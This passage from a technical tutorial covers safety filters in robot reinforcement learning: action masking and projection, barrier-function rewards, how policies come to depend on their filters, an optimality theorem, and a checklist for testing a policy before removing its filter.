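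This recommendation probably doesn't extend to larger robots. The pendulum has one action component and the quadrotor two, so random safe actions cover the feasible set quickly. Random replacement did badly on Stolz and colleagues' six-torque walking robot. A fixed backup action is a better option where sampling is hard. Combined with a penalty, it was among the best methods in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, and they also cite an energy-management study in which a fixed backup did better than random replacement.

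The masking result is out of date. Krasowski and colleagues' mask did well on the pendulum and had mixed results on the quadrotor, but they had to describe the safe actions as a box with the same centre as the full action box. This excludes many safe actions when the real safe set is slanted or off-centre. The ray and generator masks described in the previous section remove this restriction.

They also tested what the algorithm should learn from. Learning from proposals with a constant penalty for each intervention worked best for both replacement and projection. Learning from executed actions helped projection but hurt replacement, most clearly with PPO, which is designed for data from the current policy. The benefit for projection seems to contradict the 2023 benchmark, but the quadrotor results average over five very different algorithms. Both studies support learning from proposals, usually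 with a penalty.

### A decision table

The table combines these results with those of the previous sections. The times are for choosing and correcting one action after training.

| Form of constraint | Action components | Deterministic policy | Stochastic policy | Time to allow per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Any number | Scale the tanh output to the current bounds | The same, or a truncated Gaussian | Negligible |
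| Linear or convex | Up to about six | TD3 trained on proposals, with projection and a penalty | SAC trained on proposals, with projection; test the penalty | 0.1 to 4 ms in published tests |
| Linear or ellipsoidal, when a solver is too slow | Up to about six | α-projection or radial squashing | α-projection; check several seeds | Very little if a central point is known, otherwise a small linear program |
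| Fixed total, such as a fleet of bicycles | Three to five | Frank-Wolfe, if slow training is acceptable | Acceptance-rejection | A few feasibility tests, or one solver call |
| Non-convex, with a formula | Two or three | Constraint-violation flow with DDPG | Constraint-violation flow with SAC | One network evaluation, with an occasional slow projection |
| Only a pass-or-fail test | One or two for replacement; up to eight for acceptance-rejection | Verified backup action, a penalty and enough exploration noise | Verified backup with a penalty, or acceptance-rejection with a cap on the number of draws | One test per draw |

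The second column mostly reflects what researchers have tested, so a method may also work in cases it doesn't list. There is little evidence for actions with more dimensions. Bhatia and colleagues handled allocation problems with 95 dimensions, but with methods built for those problems. For a humanoid with 30 joints, the safest starting point is probably a separate interval for each joint, which takes negligible computation to enforce, with a projection only for the limits that joints share.

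The round robot belongs in the second row. Its velocity has two components, and its limits are a box and one barrier constraint, so the projection takes a fraction of a millisecond. SAC trained on proposals is a sensible first attempt, and a second set of runs with a penalty would show whether the penalty helps. If the robot's computer had no solver, α-projection would still work, because it needs only a point inside the feasible set. Standing still is such a point unless the robot is touching the obstacle, but when the robot is close to the obstacle, that point lies near the edge of the set and distorts the correction.

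## Training and deploying with or without the filter

A designer who has chosen a filter still has to decide whether to use it in training and whether to keep it in the finished machine. On a physical robot, the filter has to be on during training, but in simulation the designer can train with or without it. Removing the filter after training means the machine doesn't need a solver, a barrier function or a model of its own motion. But if the filter corrected every unsafe action the policy proposed during training, the policy may never have learned to stop proposing them.

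### A filter and a barrier reward together

Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL to produce policies that can run without a filter. During training, their closed-form filter corrects the proposals, and a barrier reward penalises the policy for needing the correction. With $a$ and $b$ as in the filter's formula, the barrier reward is

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = w\left[\min\big(a^\top u_{\text{prop}} - b,\; 0\big) + \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{prop}} - u_{\text{exec}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1\right],$$

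where $w = 100$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ in their navigation task. The first term is the amount by which the proposal misses the barrier condition. The exponential and the −1 add up to zero when the filter changes nothing and approach −1 for large corrections.

When the round robot proposes (1.0, 0.2) at its starting point, the proposal violates the condition by 0.5 and the filter changes the velocity by 0.5 m/s. The barrier reward is $100 \times (-0.5 + e^{-1} - 1) \approx -113$. For comparison, one step at full speed towards the goal earns 20 in the navigation task. The proposal (0.5, 0.2) produces the same movement without the penalty. The first term keeps its slope up to the limit, so a proposal only 0.01 m/s too fast still loses about 1 point. A squared-distance penalty would have almost no slope there.

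In the navigation task, a round agent moves through a square room with obstacles. Positions and the goal are random, and the agent moves at the velocity it commands. Yang and colleagues trained four versions and measured how often each reached the goal in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
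| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Ordinary training | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter did nearly as well as the best policy when deployed with the filter, but worse than an ordinarily trained policy when deployed without it. The barrier reward accounts for almost all of the success without the filter. Adding the filter during training raised that success rate from 91.9% to 92.7%, which is within the sampling error of 1,000 tests. With random disturbances to the agent's velocity, the gap was wider, at 91.7% against 87.6%. The choice of test environments is unlikely to explain this wider gap, but luck in training might, since the paper reports no repeated training runs.

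The filter helped most clearly during training, when both filtered versions learned quickly and stayed safe. Even the best policy failed about seven times as often when its filter was turned off. The figure for ordinary training is easy to beat, since that policy directly lost only 1 point for a collision.

### How a policy comes to depend on its filter

Suppose the round robot's policy proposes (1.0, 0.2) in every state. With the filter on, the robot slows down near the obstacle, slides around it and carries on. With the filter off, it drives in a straight line and hits the obstacle after about 1.02 seconds. If the reward depends only on the executed motion, nothing in training discourages this policy.

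Training with the filter can even favour unsafe proposals. Full speed earns the most reward when no obstacle is near. Because the network shares its weights across states, "always drive fast" is easier to learn than "drive fast, but slow down near obstacles", and both earn the same reward because the filter slows the agent near obstacles either way. The filtered agent also never visits states beyond the limit, so it gets no practice at recovering from them.

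Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, measured how often agents trained with a filter come to depend on it. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using several kinds of filter and ten random seeds per setting, and tested every agent with its filter on and off. They call an agent dependent if its return and success rate drop significantly without the filter.

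In two-dimensional docking, PPO agents trained with one filter that switches to a backup controller succeeded in 92% of tests with the filter on and 34% with it off. A penalty of 0.001 for each step on which the filter intervened changed these rates to 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, agents trained with the same penalty did not depend on the filter, succeeding in 89% of tests with it on and 92% with it off. None of the pendulum agents depended on it either. Within a single setting, only some seeds produced dependent agents. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always risks making agents dependent on it, and that penalizing interventions makes dependence less likely.

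They also found that agents trained without any filter, but with a penalty for violations, were consistently among the best when tested unfiltered. This is consistent with the 91.9% for the barrier reward alone. If the finished policy has to run without a filter and violations during training do no harm, a designer may not need the filter.

### The humanoid tests

Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with the filter and the barrier reward, then ran the policies on the real robot with no filter. In the first task, the barrier function was the horizontal gap to the nearest obstacle. A camera located the obstacles, and the software treated them as cylinders. The robot changed its velocity to avoid them even when it was commanded to walk straight toward one.

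The second task was climbing stairs, with the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser as the barrier function. The policy set the positions of 12 leg joints 50 times per second. It had no direct input about the stairs and relied on data about the robot's own joints and motion. The robot climbed wooden steps 14 cm high and two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors. It also climbed steps 30 cm high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the filter and barrier reward.

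The tests show that the method can work on a real humanoid, but not how often it fails, because the paper doesn't report the number of trials or failures. In simulation, the filter protected only a simplified model of the robot, either its horizontal velocity or the position of one foot, and not its balance. Without a filter, nothing checks an action before the motors receive it, so the lower bound on $h$ that Yang and colleagues prove for filtered motion doesn't apply. They leave the filter out partly because noisy position estimates make it unreliable on hardware. The policy also receives noisy estimates, but it has trained with them.

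### Whether a filter lowers the achievable reward

Designers also worry that leaving the filter on might block exploration that would have led to a better policy. A policy that keeps proposing forbidden actions can also make the machine oscillate at the edge of the safe set, which engineers call chattering. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the best return achievable with a suitable filter is no lower than the best achievable under the safety requirement alone.

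Their proof starts from $\Omega^*$, the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever. The set $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contains the actions after which every possible next state is still in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter $\phi(s,a)$ always returns an action from $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and leaves $a$ unchanged if $a$ is already in that set.

An agent that trains with the filter as part of its environment has an optimal value that satisfies

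$$V(s) = \sup_{a}\Big\{ r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\,\big|\,s,\phi(s,a)\big]\Big\},$$

where $\sup$ is the highest value that the choice of action can reach or approach. For an agent that may choose only safe actions, the equation is

$$V(s) = \sup_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\,\big|\,s,a\big]\Big\}.$$

Over all possible proposals $a$, the values of $\phi(s,a)$ are exactly the safe actions. The two equations therefore maximize over the same actions, and because of discounting they have the same unique bounded solution. If a policy's return in the filtered environment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible there, then the policy combined with its filter has a return within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy that is always safe.

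Safety can still reduce reward. An agent that must detour around a forbidden zone loses the 3 units that the shortcut would have earned. By the theorem, using a filter to enforce the detour causes no further loss.

It assumes that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, rewards are bounded, neither the environment nor the filter changes over time, and a perfect filter exists. It also states that any algorithm proven to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges in the filtered environment, provided it still explores enough there.

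### Whether practical filters meet the assumptions

Most barrier filters are more cautious than a perfect filter. With steps of 0.1 s, a perfect filter would let the round robot drive straight at the obstacle at 1 m/s until the gap was 0.1 m, which takes 0.9 seconds from the starting point. With the barrier filter at $\alpha = 0.5$, the same approach takes 4.6 seconds. If the reward depends on speed, the best return is lower under the barrier filter than under a perfect one.

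The proof's central step still applies to such a filter, whatever the feasible set $A(s)$, as long as the filter always returns an action from $A(s)$ and leaves the actions in it unchanged. Projection does both. Training through a projection therefore doesn't reduce the achievable return below that of the best policy that obeys $A(s)$. The constraint lowers the achievable return only to the extent that $A(s)$ excludes good safe actions.

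Random disturbances can make a perfect filter impossible. The definition requires every possible next state to be safe, but a Gaussian disturbance has no upper limit. In the disturbed navigation task of Yang and colleagues, even a stationary agent has a tiny chance of being pushed into an obstacle, so $\Omega^*$ is empty. A designer therefore has to assume a bound on the disturbances.

Learned filters sometimes allow unsafe actions and sometimes block safe ones. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a camera-based filter that prevented a robot arm from spilling a bag's contents but also stopped it from lifting the bag. According to the paper, such filters learn their safety values mostly from the actions of a cautious safety policy, so the values are unreliable for the actions that a task policy proposes.

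Some filters also change during training. RL-CBF, the method of Cheng and colleagues, keeps refitting its model of the machine, so the environment that the policy experiences keeps changing. Finally, PPO and SAC with neural networks have no general convergence proof that the theorem could carry over. The zero-gradient problem can also keep a policy from reaching an optimum that exists according to the theorem.

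### Experiments on the pair of policy and filter

Oh and colleagues tested their claim with a simulated car on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The car had to drive to a goal between pillars, or circle quickly inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car could come to a safe stop. A second filter used a learned estimate of safety.

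Over five runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations during training. The filter using a learned estimate allowed some, but fewer than either CPO or an unfiltered SAC whose episodes ended at a violation. Both filtered versions matched or exceeded the returns of these baselines. On the circling task, the version with the simulating filter learned fastest and earned clearly higher returns than the others.

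The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy, which lasted 100,000 or 150,000 steps. The researchers had already trained the fallback policy for two million simulated steps. The filtered policies matched the baselines' returns, but this doesn't show that they were optimal, because the best possible return on these tasks is unknown.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a task whose optimum is known. A point moves along a line, and its acceleration must lie between −1 and 1. The point must stay within 1 unit of the origin, but the reward is highest 2 units away, so the best controller drives the point to the edge of this range and brakes just in time.

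FAITH trains its filter as a neural network that minimises

$$\lVert u_{\text{exec}} - u_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; Q_h(s,u_{\text{exec}}) + \delta\big).$$

A learned critic $Q_h$ estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the machine acts as safely as possible from then on. A positive value indicates a violation. The margin is $\delta$, and $\lambda$ grows to a large value during training. If no action is safe, the second term still steers the filter towards the least harmful one. PPO trains the task policy through the filter, using only the task reward.

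The table gives average returns, and the share of episodes without a violation, for controllers on this task.

| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO through an exact barrier filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| FAITH | −220.64 | 100% |
| FAITH, with a policy not trained through the filter | −230.45 | 97.52% |
| PPO through a barrier that ignores the acceleration limit, α = 0.5 | −241.39 | 99.95% |
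| The same, α = 3 | −187.46 | 0% |

The second row supports the theorem most directly, since PPO with an exact filter came within 0.03 of the optimum. In the fifth row, an unsuitable filter lowered the return by about 10% and still let a few violations through.

FAITH also controlled a simulated G1 humanoid with 29 joints that had to keep its whole body out of regions representing people. While walking, the humanoid was safe in 99.95% of episodes and kept 97% of the return of an unfiltered policy, which was safe in 80.37%. A simple barrier on the commanded velocity did almost as well, with 99.71% of episodes safe and nearly the same return. When strong pushes unbalanced the robot, FAITH was safe in 85.45% of episodes and the best simple barrier in 84.52%, a difference that could be due to chance. FAITH's humanoid learned to fall away from the protected region, but its return was lower.

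Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to their method but note that it doesn't guarantee the safety of a learned filter. They report no statistics for their demonstrations on a physical G1, which used boxes in place of a person.

### The same policy with and without its filter

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured each policy's return with and without the filter. A simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, could earn up to 250 points for flying a figure of eight. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure, so perfect tracking would have broken them. The researchers used a predictive safety filter and combined three changes to training. They filtered every action, subtracted $w$ times the squared size of each correction from the reward, and started episodes only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan.

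| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, $w = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, $w = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $w = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $w = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

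The policy that had the highest return with its filter (214.1) was almost useless without it (31.2). This result is consistent with both the theorem and the CBF-RL ablation, because the theorem covers only the return of the policy and filter together. In the ablation, the corresponding figures were 98.8% with the filter and 38.7% without it.

In the filtered environment, the round robot that always proposes (1.0, 0.2) does exactly as well as one that proposes each of the corrected velocities itself. A penalty for corrections makes the second robot score higher. Any positive penalty is enough in principle, but a small one may not overcome the errors of training, as the row for $w = 1$ shows, and a large one can make the policy too cautious, as the row for $w = 100$ suggests.

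A policy can earn about the same return without the filter and still break limits. In the tests, none of the policies broke a limit with the filter on, but all of them did with it off, including the two whose returns barely changed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the filter, even after training with a correction penalty.

Among the policies deployed with the filter, training with it raised the return only slightly, from 210.3 for the better baseline trained without it to 214.1. The larger benefits were nearly violation-free training and faster learning. Each training step took about five times as long as in standard training, but the version with all three changes converged best, and filtering with safe starts passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. The remaining violations (0.22%) came from softening the constraints to keep the filter's optimisation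 problem solvable.

Each version flew five times on a real Crazyflie with the filter on. The best policy trained with the filter scored 316.1 out of 375. Policies trained without the filter scored 263.5 when training included no penalty for violations and 311.7 when it did.

### Adding a filter only after training

A designer may also receive a finished policy that was trained without a filter. Adding one usually makes the policy safer, but the rest of the policy's behaviour may not work well with the filter's corrections. In the FAITH experiments, a policy trained without the filter scored 8.96 on a circling task like that of Oh and colleagues, while one trained with it scored 19.20.

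Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extended the optimality theorem to two-player games in which both players keep to safe actions. They trained four-legged robots to race each other to opposite ends of a small field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Policies that trained with a learned filter and kept it won 76.5% of simulated games. Adding the same filter to policies from four other training methods raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a version with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter lowered the win rate of the best of these policies from 68.1% to 46.0%.

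The corrections can also push a robot into situations that its training didn't cover. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) describes this for diffusion policies, which learn to imitate recorded demonstrations. With a person nearby, the robot succeeded 43% of the time with a barrier filter that pushed it aside, and 80% of the time with a filter that only slowed it down along its intended path.

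A filter added after training can also improve performance if the original policy is bad enough. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), adding a filter raised simulated traffic flow from 0.87 to about 1.2 vehicles per second, because collisions no longer kept vehicles from reaching their exits. Only the filters that relied on a backup manoeuvre prevented every collision.

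### Testing a policy before removing its filter

A designer who wants to remove a filter should test the policy both ways in simulation first.

1. Train several copies with different random seeds and test each one separately. Dependence can appear in some copies and not in others, so the result for one copy says little about the next.
2. Choose a large set of starting states, including some close to the limits, and add realistic sensor noise and delays. Run each episode twice from the same state with the same disturbances, once with the filter on and once with it off.
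3. Count violations with the simulator's own collision and limit checks. Neither the return nor the success rate is a substitute, as the quadrotor with $w = 10$ shows.
4. In the filtered runs, record how often and how strongly the filter corrects the policy. Frequent large corrections are a sign of dependence. Rare ones don't prove that the policy is safe, since one missing correction can be enough for a collision.
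5. Fix the acceptable violation rate in advance and run enough episodes to check it. If $n$ independent episodes pass without a violation, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one episode in 1,000 fails therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without a single violation.
6. If the unfiltered runs fail the test, raise the penalty for corrections, retrain and repeat all the tests on new starting states. If they keep failing, keep the filter.
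7. If they pass, run the physical machine with the filter on at first and record every proposal that the filter changes. Remove only the parts of the filter whose failure the designer could afford. Clipping torques to their limits takes almost no computation, so there is little reason ever to remove it.
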